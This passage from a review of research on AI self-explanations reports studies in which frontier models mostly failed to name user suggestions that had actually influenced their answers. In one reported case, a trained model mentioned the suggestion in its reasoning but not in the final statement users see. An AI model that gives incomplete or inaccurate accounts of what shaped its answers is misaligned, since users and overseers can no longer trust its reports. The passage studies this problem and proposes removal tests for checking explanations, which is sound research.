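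Newer models also fail when the question is simply whether they used a piece of information. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models factual questions, each with an answer suggested by the user. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but at most once in four attempts without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it.

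Each model had to end its response by naming any information it had relied on. Zhou and colleagues scored each model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it named and the share of other suggestions it correctly left out. Guessing would score 50%, and the eleven models scored between 50% and 66%. Nine of them named only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 named 55% of them, but also 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

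As in the experiment with tweets, training on the results of removal tests helped, raising Qwen3-8B's score from 49% to 86%. Three other open models also reached 85% to 90%. A model trained to mention the suggestion in its reasoning scored 74% when Zhou and colleagues judged its reasoning, but only 50% when they judged its final statement, which is the part users see.

Longer written explanations are harder to check because they may not name particular words. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that two measures of faithfulness for such explanations can differ substantially on which ones are best. Reporting a single score therefore has the same problem as comparing saliency methods with only one deletion test.

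None of these three studies of self-explanations tested aspect-level sentiment, but the removal checks would be easy to adapt. If a model labels the food positive and gives "great" as its reason, redacting "great" should change or weaken that label and leave the service label unchanged. Correct labels are a weak test because anyone reading the review could guess the same word. If the model instead labeled the food negative and gave "great" as its reason, redacting "dreadful" would show whether the opinion about the service had caused the mistake.
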